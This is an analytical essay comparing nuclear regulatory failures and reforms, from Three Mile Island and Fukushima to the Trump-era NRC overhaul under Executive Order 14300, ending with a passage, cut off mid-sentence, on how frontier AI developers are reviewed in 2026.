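On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and one year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees. The deadlines are paused only if the applicant is at fault, so the NRC loses money if a review runs late because the agency is short of staff.

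The order also directed the NRC to weigh the benefits of nuclear power to the economy and national security alongside safety. The agency had to reorganise, cut staff, reconsider its radiation limits and rewrite its regulations. Final rules were due by 23 November 2026, but the agency missed that deadline. In September its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the overhaul to continue well into 2027 (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

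### A dismissal, a resignation and the Energy Department

On the evening of 13 June 2025, the White House sent Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner, an email dismissing him. According to ProPublica, no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Hanson had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence. In explaining the dismissal, the President's team said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" and cited none of the grounds for removal in the 1974 Act.

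Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long argued for relaxing standards she thought excessive, resigned that summer, citing family reasons. Three anonymous sources told Camacho about a White House meeting at which the head of presidential personnel made clear to her that Energy Secretary Chris Wright was in charge. Two of them said she was furious afterwards. If their account is right, even a commissioner who wanted looser regulation objected to taking direction from the Energy Department.

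The Energy Department's authority over the NRC is mostly informal. A steering committee oversees the NRC's reforms. Its members are the NRC's executive director, its general counsel (who came from the Energy Department) and Seth Cohen, a lawyer at the department. At a meeting in Idaho in 2025, Cohen told colleagues to assume the NRC was "going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records that ProPublica reviewed. Cohen's boast does not prove that the department controls the NRC, and two department officials told Camacho that the department's representative inside the NRC had never told commissioners how to vote on a particular item.

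David Wright, who chaired the NRC in 2025 (and is not the Energy Secretary of the same surname), testified to the Senate that Cohen had expected the NRC to "sort of rubber-stamp" reactor designs that the Energy and Defense departments had cleared. Wright said he had pushed back. Another person familiar with the meeting said Cohen had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time.

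Executive Order 14300 came fairly close to asking the NRC to rubber-stamp designs that either department had tested and shown to work safely. The NRC was to examine only the new risks of commercial use. The rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 is more cautious. Applicants can use the departments' evidence, but they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to the announcement, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026). Stephen Burns, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, thought the real test would be how the agency handled designs the departments had already approved.

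### Fewer people and more rules to write

ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals across the NRC between late January 2025 and mid-February 2026. The agency had hired nearly 350 people in the last year of the Biden administration. The losses were particularly heavy in the reactor and materials safety teams and among people with at least ten years' experience. According to Camacho, about a third of those who left took a buyout that the government offered to all federal workers.

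The remaining staff must handle 27 rulemakings covering 47 regulations, plus 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to Nieh from Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the committees that fund the NRC (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

Nieh joined the commission in December 2025, and Trump made him chairman in January 2026, when Republicans held a three-to-two majority on the commission. In June he said that "independence does not mean isolation" and that the NRC could speed up licensing without compromising safety (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

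The most disputed proposal, issued on 15 July 2026, would change the NRC's radiation rules. The existing rules are based on the assumption that any dose may do some harm, in proportion to its size, so companies must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are below the legal limit. The NRC proposed to drop this requirement and rely on defined thresholds instead. Companies could in some cases average a worker's dose over several years, so that a high dose in one year would be acceptable if the others were low. They could also request higher limits for the public in certain areas.

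In September the NRC proposed an overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes it as the latest step in carrying out the President's order. Earlier internal drafts would have cut inspection time for emergency preparedness by 56%, according to a CNN report that ProPublica cites. That cut would be worrying because poor emergency planning left residents unprepared at both Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

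### What the Supreme Court changed

The President's power to fire Hanson was legally doubtful in 2025, but it no longer is. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Trump could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving any of the reasons listed in its statute. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent Congress had relied on when it designed the NRC and dozens of other agencies.

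The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because it thought central banking had a special history going back to the country's founding. The NRC opened in 1975 and can't make that argument. It also can't argue that its work is too technical for politics, according to The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), because the Court left protection only to bodies that exercise no executive power.

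The commissioners still vote on licences, and the law still requires reasonable assurance that a reactor will not endanger the public. A court could strike down a licence issued without that assurance, but judges usually review the decision after it is made and may not know enough engineering to second-guess it. A commissioner who votes against a reactor the President wants can be fired the same day. In September 2025, before the ruling, the two Democratic commissioners told a Senate committee that they could lose their jobs this way, including over safety rules.

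The Regulatory Review concludes that accidents are now more likely unless others compensate. Operators must carry private insurance, so the Review suggests that insurers could charge higher premiums to companies that analyse their risks badly. That would help, but an insurer would also depend on the company for much of its information.

### Who decides when to get a second opinion

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel, had asked for more analysis of improbable accidents. Executive Order 14300 cut the committee's work to the minimum the law requires, and Congress has since considered lowering that minimum.

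A July 2026 draft from the Office of Rep. Harshbarger (2026) would have had the committee review licence applications only "if the Commission specifically requests". Harshbarger argued that the NRC had acquired its own experts since the committee began in the 1950s, and that reviewing every application equally could hold up the novel designs that most needed attention. Democrats warned that the bill could sideline independent experts (Portuondo, 2026, *House Republicans tee up vote on nuclear bills*). They had a good point, because a regulator that has overlooked a problem will not know to ask for help with it.

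The amended bill lets the committee itself decline an application that contains nothing novel or noteworthy. According to Finan (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill*, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, made changes to the bill a condition of his support. The House passed the bill in the week of 9 November with five other nuclear bills, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. One of the others would end hearings on uncontested reactor licences. Another would make the Energy Department publish its reactor authorisations within 24 hours, which would expose some of its decisions to outside criticism. There were no reports of a Senate vote on the six by early December. Any that do not become law before this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

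On 17 November, without waiting for Congress, the NRC published a rule that ends its advisory committee's automatic review of licence renewals and stops the committee from starting general safety studies without the commissioners' approval. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, supports the rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

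The time savings look modest. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026) gives the NRC's estimate as 87.5 hours per renewal, or about 7,400 hours over the 85 renewals it expects. Cutting back the committee's regular reviews of safety research would save nearly ten times as much. Many renewals are probably routine, and the commissioners can still refer an unusual one to the committee. The limit on the committee's own studies is a bigger loss, because it leaves the choice of questions to the agency whose work the committee is supposed to check.

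### The case for a less cautious regulator

Supporters of the reforms argue that a regulator can harm the public by being too careful. If the NRC delays a reactor, people may instead get their electricity from a plant that pollutes the air, and the NRC is not held responsible for the resulting illnesses. The President's order accuses the NRC of protecting Americans from "the most remote risks" without proper regard for the cost. The order also suggests that hourly fees reward the agency for slow reviews.

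The order's main evidence is historical. Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Since then the NRC has authorised far fewer, and only two of those have entered commercial operation.

Some rules also suit new designs badly. The NRC wrote many of them for very large reactors. A fence of a certain height may be pointless around a small reactor buried in the ground, and a cluster of small reactors with modern controls may not need as many operators per reactor. These complaints are sensible regardless of how much risk one thinks people should accept.

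Supporters also consider the matter urgent because data centres, electric vehicles and cryptocurrency mining are raising demand for electricity. Trump wants US nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, and his order names artificial intelligence as one of the industries that need the power. The evidence so far suggests that faster licensing is possible. On 9 November 2026 the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a four-reactor plant in Texas, within 18 months. Simon August (2026) reported in the Daily Caller article *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that it was the third advanced reactor project to get one that year.

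The last argument for White House direction is democratic. How much risk to accept in return for cheaper or cleaner power is partly a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority. Voters can't remove a commissioner, but they do choose the president. Even the Kemeny Commission wanted a single administrator inside the executive branch. Both parties in Congress had also already asked for change. The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in 2024, directed the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

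The order's own figures weaken the historical argument. They imply that companies obtained approval for reactors they never finished, so something other than the NRC's decisions stopped those projects. Lyman blames cheap natural gas and a lack of financing, and calls the reforms an experiment in whether regulation was ever the obstacle. Regulation may still have made reactors too expensive to finish. But Dow, the chemical company whose site would host Long Mott, has not committed to building it, even with a permit.

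The democratic argument is better, though it is a stronger case for Congress changing the law than for officials privately instructing the NRC. Voters can judge a president's nuclear policy only if they can see which decisions were the President's, and the NRC's published votes would not show them that. Three NRC officials told Camacho that the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction.

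### The return of an old conflict

Allison Macfarlane, another Obama-era chair, told Camacho that the NRC is not independent if the White House or other parts of the government tell it how to do its work. She described this as politicians and the industry influencing the regulator at the public's expense. Congress had a similar worry when it split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

Promoting and regulating nuclear power are still the jobs of separate agencies, so the old arrangement has not fully returned. The Energy Department can't issue a commercial reactor licence. But the department, which is responsible for building up nuclear power, is now helping to rewrite the safety rules, and the President has told the regulator that its mission includes "facilitating nuclear power". Japan's NISA also had its own legal duties, but it belonged to a ministry that wanted more reactors.

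Some of the critics want more nuclear power. Scott Morris, who retired in 2025 as the NRC's second most senior career manager, voted for Trump twice and supports deregulation, but thinks political appointees now have dangerous influence over the agency's decisions. Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that favours faster licensing, said the NRC was already getting faster before the White House intervened. Her group wants only technical experts to write and review the rules, partly because the NRC's reputation helps American companies sell reactors abroad.

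Several officials told ProPublica that staff now hesitate to raise concerns that the industry or the White House might dislike. This is hard to verify from outside because unraised concerns leave no record. Murray and Kaptur asked the NRC for every formal disagreement staff had filed over the reforms. A short list could mean that staff agree with the changes or that they are afraid to object.

### What the industry asked for

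The companies had unusual access to the White House. While Trump was preparing his nuclear orders, leaders of many nuclear start-ups saw drafts and could suggest edits, according to documents that ProPublica viewed. Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist whose fund has invested in a nuclear fuel company and a reactor company, questioned at least one candidate for a senior nuclear post at the Energy Department. Chris Wright sat on the board of Oklo, a reactor company, until he became Energy Secretary.

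The start-up Valar Atomics and two other companies sued to remove the NRC's authority over their reactors. Lawyers following the case expected the courts to dismiss it quickly, but Trump's appointees pushed for a settlement. Cohen also handed out Valar hats inside the NRC until its ethics officials warned him that this probably broke the rules. The hats are a minor embarrassment, but the settlement could matter a great deal if it weakens the NRC's control over a whole class of reactors.

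Valar's chief executive has also called radiation limits one of the main barriers to the industry's growth. An Energy Department memo cited the $1 million to $2 million that Valar would save on shielding for each reactor as a reason to relax the limits. The department left its own radiation health experts out of the discussions, according to ProPublica's sources. In January 2026 it dropped its version of the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard, and Wright's memo said this was meant to advance the department's talks with the NRC. Six months later the NRC proposed dropping its own version.

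AI companies have a less direct interest in all this. They need electricity for data centres, and reactor start-ups have been courting them as customers. Cohen told the American Nuclear Society that the reactors were essential to powering AI, and compared losing the AI race to the Nazis getting the atomic bomb first. An official who believes that will find it hard to wait for another year of safety analysis. AI power demand gave the government a reason to hurry, but neither ProPublica nor Camacho describes an AI developer asking the NRC to relax a particular rule.

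### Political direction, with some industry influence behind it

The changes have more than one cause. Hanson's dismissal was political direction, and no published evidence suggests that a company requested it. The staff losses came largely from cuts and pressures across the federal government. They don't fit a theory of capture well either, because companies that want licences quickly need staff to review their applications.

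Order 14300 itself is harder to classify. The start-ups had a motive to influence it and a way to do so, and influence through the White House can still be capture. But ProPublica does not identify an edit that reached the final text. Trump had his own reasons to want more reactors, and Congress had already demanded greater efficiency. An independent NRC would probably have sped up its reviews too, so it might have issued Long Mott's permit at about the same time.

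The radiation proposal comes closest to capture. A company complained about a limit, and a government department cited that company's savings, then pressed the NRC to change its rules. An independent regulator might have relaxed the old standard, which many experts thought companies sometimes had to apply too strictly. It seems less likely to have dropped the standard entirely, since many prominent radiation specialists opposed that. However, the proposal is not final, and the President had told the NRC to reconsider the standard in May 2025, before the department's January 2026 memo. Political direction is therefore enough to explain why the NRC acted, though industry influence may have shaped some of what it proposed.

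The loss of openness has already harmed the public, because people can no longer see what the NRC would have proposed by itself. Whether the public has been harmed in other ways is mostly unknown. Any effects on safety will take longer to appear. Long Mott's permit does not allow it to operate, and even at an operating plant, Davis-Besse, corrosion went unnoticed for at least four years when the regulator had fewer distractions.

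Even a decade without an accident would prove little. Suppose each of 90 reactors has a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage per year. The country should then expect one such accident about every 220 years. If weaker regulation doubled the risk, the average interval would fall to about 110 years, but the chance of an accident-free decade would fall only from 96% to 91%.

Murray and Kaptur therefore asked the NRC for baseline figures on radiation doses, inspection findings and enforcement, and asked what results would make it restore a rule it had removed. Radiation doses would be the most useful of these figures, since inspection findings could fall either because plants had become safer or because the NRC was sending fewer inspectors.

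## Features the nuclear cases share and where they differ

Regulation went wrong for different reasons in the five cases. Bad management explains much of what the American regulator, the NRC, missed before 1979. Industry influence helped delay the inspection of Davis-Besse, and it was stronger at NISA, Japan's regulator before Fukushima. Chubu Electric deceived NISA's successor, the NRA, over Hamaoka, and the White House now directs much of what the NRC does. But many of the same arrangements made these regulators vulnerable.

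The table compares eight of those features. "Present" means the evidence shows the feature in that case, "absent" means the evidence points against it, and "unclear" means the evidence is mixed or missing.

| Feature | NRC before 1979 | NRC, 2001–2002 | NISA | NRA at Hamaoka | NRC, 2025–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty or pressure to promote the industry | Present | Unclear | Present | Unclear | Present |
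| Information dependence | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Review after the money is spent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Safety issues deferred without a deadline | Present | Unclear | Present | Absent | Unclear |
| Old plants exempt from new rules | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
| Voluntary measures in place of requirements | Unclear | Present | Present | Absent | Unclear |
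| No strong second reviewer | Present | Unclear | Present | Present | Unclear |
| Credibility that rests on past approvals | Unclear | Absent | Present | Unclear | Unclear |

NISA had all eight features. Its successor, the NRA, had only three for certain and still accepted false earthquake figures, so the number of features does not measure the danger.

### Promotion and past approvals

A regulator that is supposed to help an industry grow will see a closed reactor as partly its own failure, so it has a reason to let the plant run when the evidence is ambiguous. The clearest example is Japan's regulator, NISA, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NAIIC, the Diet's commission, found that the main purpose of Japan's nuclear laws had also been to promote it.

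The United States and Japan both separated nuclear regulation from promotion. In the United States, the regulator no longer had a duty to promote the industry, but the staff stayed, and the Kemeny Commission still found promotional attitudes five years later. The separation seems to have worked better in Japan, where the Nuclear Regulation Authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart.

Pressure on the regulator can also return. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 made the NRC rewrite its mission statement so that licensing "does not unnecessarily limit" the benefits of nuclear technology. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, calls this a fundamental departure from putting safety first. That seems overstated, since a regulator can avoid needless limits without favouring anyone. The goals of the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, are more worrying. In *Are pro-nuclear politics a threat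 to public safety?*, Fairley quotes him as saying, "Licences are issued. Shovels go in the ground." Nieh added that the building should be safe and secure, but the number of building sites measures how well the industry is doing rather than how well the NRC regulates it.

Past approvals give regulators a different motive for leniency. A regulator that has assured the public that a plant is safe cannot demand a major improvement without inviting people to ask why it approved the plant. This problem was acute for NISA because opponents could use a new requirement against it in court.

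Japan replaced its nuclear regulator and made every reactor apply again, so the new agency, the NRA, had no approvals of its own to defend when it started. It gains more each time it lets a reactor restart. According to WISE International (2026), a campaign group, the NRA scrapped its whole review of the Hamaoka plant after the fraud there, so it did not defend its earlier work in that case. Recalculating the earthquake risk at other plants could be more embarrassing, because some of them are already running. Nobody has shown that the risk of embarrassment is why the NRA refuses to run its own calculations.

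The NRC's staff drafted a shutdown order for Davis-Besse even though the agency had rated the plant highly. Lochbaum (2016) recalls in *Rapid Regulator Response* that in April 2002 the NRC announced that it considered Davis-Besse one of the country's best plants on the same day that it reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety.

### False evidence and second opinions

When reviewers work from a company's file, its mistakes, omissions and lies carry over into their review. Chubu deceived the NRA this way. In some cases, Jiji Press reported, Chubu's staff had picked from nearly 30,000 data points, and the reviewers saw only their selection.

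Regulators have mostly tried to stop companies from submitting false information by punishing them afterwards. FirstEnergy paid more than $33 million in penalties over Davis-Besse, but Chubu's staff continued to falsify data even after the NRA started asking questions. Japan's whistleblower scheme worked better, although the tip came 17 months after the NRA had accepted Chubu's figures. According to WISE International, the NRA also decided to send other companies a notice urging them to prepare their documents properly, but a dishonest company can ignore it.

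A second reviewer can catch what the first missed if it asks different questions or looks at different evidence. Before 1979, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was the only body independent of the NRC's staff that regularly reviewed safety. Its members worked part-time, generally met once a month and had very few staff, so they relied on the NRC to follow up on their concerns.

In *The Need for Change* (1979), the Kemeny Commission proposed giving the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards more staff, the right to take part in licensing hearings, and the power to initiate rulemaking. It also proposed that the committee no longer have to review every application. The NRC's recent decision to end automatic reviews of licence renewals is in line with that last proposal, but its decision to limit the committee's own safety studies runs against the commission's proposals to strengthen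 the committee.

Japan's second reviewer before Fukushima, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), had written the guidelines on blackouts, so it was unlikely to notice that they were too weak. The 2012 reform merged the NSC and the primary regulator into the NRA. NAIIC had wanted the regulator's functions consolidated, especially for emergencies, and the confusion of March 2011 made a good case for this. But the merger left nobody to check the NRA's review of Hamaoka.

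Adding another public body does not always add a second review, because a company may be able to choose the more lenient body and be reviewed only there. The US Energy Department now authorises some reactors itself. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff, one of whom objected that companies would be able to choose their regulator.

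### Money already spent and problems put off

A regulator can easily reject a design before the plant is built. Once the company has built it, a refusal wastes the investment and may leave customers short of electricity. When the Kemeny Commission reported, 92 American plants had construction permits but were still unfinished. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Chubu later built a 22-metre sea wall at Hamaoka for reactors that never got through their review.

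The American remedy was the combined licence, which lets the NRC settle the design before construction starts, but companies do not have to use it. Long Mott has only a construction permit, so if its owners build the plant, its final safety review will again come after they have spent most of the money. A combined licence also does not help a regulator decide whether to shut a plant that is already running, as at Davis-Besse.

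It is unclear how much this affects decisions. The Kemeny Commission raised it only as a possibility, and the NRA rejected Tsuruga 2 long after the owner had built the reactor.

Deferring a safety issue also favours the company, because the plant usually keeps running in the meantime and no official has to defend a decision to do nothing. The NRC's "generic issues" before 1979 are the clearest example. NISA did set a deadline for TEPCO's earthquake review but took no action when TEPCO missed it, which had the same effect.

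The Kemeny Commission wanted the regulator to set a deadline for resolving each generic issue. Twenty years later, the Project On Government Oversight was still complaining about delays. In 2004 GAO found that NRC programmes still had weaknesses that both it and the NRC had identified before the Davis-Besse incident. A deadline seems to work better when missing it has an automatic consequence. Kyushu Electric had to shut down Sendai 1 in 2020 because it had not finished its anti-terrorism facility on time.

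The Davis-Besse case is mixed. The NRC gave owners a firm date for inspecting the cracks, but its staff had known since 1994 that a leaking nozzle could corrode the reactor head and thought the problem could wait.

### Old plants and voluntary precautions

If old plants do not have to meet new rules, scientific progress improves the rules without making those plants safer. The earthquake guideline changed in 2006, but TEPCO had not reinforced any of the three Fukushima Daiichi reactors that melted down in 2011.

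Japan's remedy, compulsory backfitting, has had visible results. For example, Hamaoka could not restart without a new earthquake assessment. The Kemeny Commission had suggested a milder rule for the United States, under which the regulator would have to explain how it weighed safety against cost and would adopt an improvement unless the cost clearly outweighed the benefit. This puts the burden of argument on whoever opposes the change, which matters when the company knows far more than the regulator about its cost.

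Voluntary precautions let a company decide how much to spend on safety, and they leave the regulator without a rule to enforce if the result is poor. Japanese companies prepared for severe accidents voluntarily, and chose backup equipment that was less robust than the equipment it was meant to replace. The NRC made a smaller version of the same mistake when it accepted a list of promises from FirstEnergy instead of ordering a shutdown.

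Japan made severe-accident measures compulsory in 2013. No severe accident has tested them since, so the evidence that they work comes from inspections and drills.

Regulators can replace voluntary measures without writing a detailed rule for everything. Bennear (2015), in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, compared the United States, Britain and Norway and found that all three were converging on a mixture of legal liability, detailed rules and "management-based" regulation, which makes each company plan for the hazards of its own site. These countries adopted the management-based part after serious accidents exposed the weakness of uniform rules. The Kemeny Commission made a similar criticism of the NRC's rulebook. However, Bennear found little data on results, and the available data cast doubt on whether management-based regulation is better than detailed rules.

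### How the features reinforce one another

NISA officials were reluctant to apply new rules to old plants because they feared admitting that past approvals were wrong. They left some precautions to the companies, so the companies also decided what counted as enough. When a review showed that a plant needed work, NISA let the company postpone it.

Information dependence also makes second reviewers less useful. Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 20% of dangerous errors. If they miss different errors at random, both will miss only 4%. But suppose that in 10% of cases the company has hidden the error so well that nobody could find it in the file. To reach a total of 20%, each reviewer must then miss about 11% of the remaining errors. The share that gets past both of them is

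0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11² ≈ 0.11.

The second reviewer now reduces the failure rate from 20% to 11%, not to 4%. More reviewers of the same file could never get it below 10%. That would take different evidence, such as the contractor's reports that exposed Chubu.

Time pressure can have a similar effect, even if nobody at the NRC favours the industry. The NRC now has fixed deadlines for its reviews and has lost hundreds of staff, so the remaining reviewers have less time to do their own calculations and more reason to accept the applicant's.

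### What legal independence protects against

NISA and the NRA differ most in their legal independence, which was weak at NISA and is strong at the NRA. Chubu was still able to deceive the NRA, because independence protects a regulator from orders but doesn't help it find what a company has left out of a file.

The NRC was also legally independent in 2001, when it gave Davis-Besse extra time. This fits the conclusion of *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to be independent of politicians or the industry in practice.

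The Kemeny Commission did not consider protection from dismissal essential. It wanted the new administrator to serve a long term but be removable by the President at any time. Three former NRC chairs, Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025), take the threat more seriously. In *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, they warned that the White House's changes could undermine the agency's record. Meserve is not a habitual critic of the NRC, and had defended its conduct at Davis-Besse.

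The former officials in Bowen and Ponangi's summary also worried about secrecy. NRC commissioners have traditionally explained their votes in writing, but one participant expected that in future the public would see only the proposed and final versions of a rule, and thought the votes might stay secret for 20 or 25 years. The administrator the Kemeny Commission proposed would at least have been openly responsible to the President.

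### Cases chosen because they went wrong

This comparison includes four cases because something went wrong, and the NRC since 2025 because critics fear that something will. Selecting cases this way makes it difficult to tell which features are dangerous.

Suppose the world has 40 nuclear regulators, and the five that have failed badly all relied on companies for their evidence. If only ten of the 40 rely on companies, half of those ten failed and none of the other 30 did, so the reliance looks very dangerous. If all 40 do, 35 have relied on companies without failing badly, and the reliance does not explain which ones failed. Someone who studied only the five failures could not tell which case was true.

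Nearly all approval regimes probably depend on companies for information, because they are designed that way. Every regulator that oversees finished plants must also make decisions after the money to build them has been spent. All five cases have both features, so these features cannot explain why NISA tolerated a missed deadline and the NRA did not. They may still be necessary for some failures. For example, Chubu could not have deceived a regulator that ran all its own simulations.

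The cases include some successes. In 2001 the NRC got the owners of ten of the twelve most vulnerable reactors to meet its inspection deadline, although it depended on the owners of all twelve for information. The Onagawa and Tokai Daini plants survived the 2011 tsunami under the same regulator as Fukushima Daiichi.

*The Fukushima disaster and Japan's nuclear plant vulnerability in comparative perspective* (Lipscy et al., 2013) covers 89 coastal nuclear plants around the world, most of which had never had a serious accident. It compares the heights of each plant, its sea wall and its backup generators with the heights of waves recorded nearby. Japanese plants were relatively unprotected by international standards, though their protection varied a lot. Older plants and those owned by the largest utilities seemed particularly exposed.

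We would expect this if regulators left old plants alone and gave way to powerful companies, but there are also innocent explanations. The designers of older plants knew less about tsunamis, and the largest utilities may have built early. The study measured how exposed the plants were and did not examine what their regulators had asked for.

France is the hardest case to explain if these features are always dangerous. Devanney, in *Conflict of interest yes please*, argues that the French power producer effectively set its own safety standards without harming any member of the public, and that France got a fully independent regulator only in 2006, after building its reactors. Devanney, who advocates nuclear power, makes the early system sound looser than it was. According to Mangeon and Pallez (2017), the state had regulated nuclear safety in other legal forms since 1973.

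France's safety record is also weak evidence, because serious accidents are too rare to show much about a regulator. The cracked nozzles are better evidence for Devanney's side, because France inspected them more strictly than the independent NRC did, at a time when its own regulator was not yet independent.

### Research on independent regulators

Studies that cover many regulators avoid the mistake of looking only at failures, but the most relevant ones mostly concern fields other than nuclear power. In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty (2016) examined competition authorities, which deal with cartels and mergers, in 30 countries between 2005 and 2014. They scored how well the law protected each authority from politicians, then compared the scores with annual star ratings from a specialist publication. Those ratings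 were based on analysis by the publication's staff and a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mostly lawyers and economists.

Authorities that were more independent got better ratings, even after accounting for differences in staff numbers, legal powers and the general effectiveness of each country's government. The estimated effect was about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Authorities with more staff and wider powers also got better ratings.

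Greater formal accountability to politicians did not improve ratings, and in most versions of the analysis it was associated with slightly lower ones. The researchers suspect this is because the laws mainly required routine plans and annual reports. The result is a reason to doubt that the Japanese Cabinet's annual reports to the Diet on Fukushima reforms will do much by themselves. It is less relevant to NAIIC's proposal for a Diet committee with its own experts.

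These findings are hard to apply to reactors. The study measured independence from politicians rather than from the industry, and the quality of the regulators' work rather than its results. Only about one in seven of the experts identified for the survey answered it. Countries that give their regulators independence may also differ from others in ways the analysis did not account for.

Other research on competition policy, however, found that greater agency independence did not reliably lead to better enforcement. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) describes a comparison of national agencies in the European Union that enforce the same EU policy but have different degrees of independence, which makes it easier to separate the effect of independence from the effect of the law.

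The two results need not conflict, because an agency can analyse cases well and still enforce the law poorly. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) point out that the usual argument depends on several steps: the law must make the regulator independent in practice, independence must improve its decisions, and those decisions must improve outcomes. The second step failed at Hamaoka, because the NRA made an independent decision based on false evidence.

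Offshore drilling is closer to nuclear power, since it also involves rare and catastrophic accidents. Britain introduced new offshore safety rules after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988. Acheampong and colleagues observed that the belief that safety had improved under them rested largely on anecdotes, and tested it with statistics from 1995 to 2011. They studied whether the type of regulation affects safety, but did not examine the effect of having an independent regulator.

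In *Breaking the iron triangle around nuclear safety regulation*, Andrews-Speed and Putra (2024) studied France, Japan and India and concluded that a serious accident can create the opportunity to set up an independent regulator, though the attitudes of the political elite matter most. If countries often reform after accidents, a simple comparison of accident records could make independent regulators look more dangerous than others, even though the accidents happened before those regulators were set up.

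The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) considers every characteristic on its list for an effective nuclear regulator necessary, but none sufficient by itself. Hamaoka supports the view that independence is not sufficient. It is harder to establish that every characteristic is necessary, because a single good regulator that lacked one would disprove it, and France before 2006 may have had such a regulator.

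Researchers could learn more by tracking one hazard across many countries than by counting accidents. The cracked nozzles would suit such a study because dozens of reactors had similar parts. Researchers could record when each regulator learned of the problem, how soon it required inspections, and what the inspections found. The study would include regulators that acted early as well as those that waited, and it could be done without waiting for a meltdown.

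## Who reviews frontier AI developers in 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In the United States, Britain and Europe, the developer decides when to release one. None of the bodies that review these models there can block a release by refusing to approve it, as nuclear regulators in Japan and the United States can block a reactor from starting.

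Developers make that decision under their own safety frameworks, which are documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what safeguards it will apply. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and its highest risk rating is "Critical". On 3 September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to get that rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model got the rating because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

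OpenAI put the model on sale despite its Critical rating, after isolating it more strictly inside the company, monitoring everything it did there, and strengthening the protections against misuse. These may be good precautions, but OpenAI wrote the criteria, rated the model and judged whether the precautions were enough, as if a nuclear utility wrote the licensing rules as well as the safety report.

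### What each reviewer can do

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, is a research organisation inside a government department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. California assigned its existing Office of Emergency Services to collect reports from developers, while New York is setting up a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Some private companies and nonprofits also do evaluations.

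| Reviewer | Can it block a release? | Role in the safety framework | Who supplies the evidence | Who grants access to models | Who pays | May it publish? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | Not in advance, but it can restrict a model already on the market | Receives it without approving it | The developer, plus the office's own evaluations | The developer, which the office can compel | The EU | Yes, except confidential information |
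| UK AISI | No | No formal role | Its own tests, plus what developers share | The developer, voluntarily | The UK government | Yes, though it does not name every model it tests |
| US CAISI | No | No formal role | Its own tests, plus what developers share | The developer, voluntarily | The US government | Yes |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No | None; the developer publishes it | The developer | Nobody; the office does not test models | The state | Anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 |
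| New York's new office, from 2027 | No | None to approve it | The developer | Nobody; the law gives it no testing role | The state, which can charge developers | Yearly reports |
| Private evaluators | No | None, unless the developer invites comment | Their own tests, plus what developers share | The developer, by agreement | Developers, donors or investors | Depends on the agreement |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. The state's attorney general can seek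 up to $1 million per violation.

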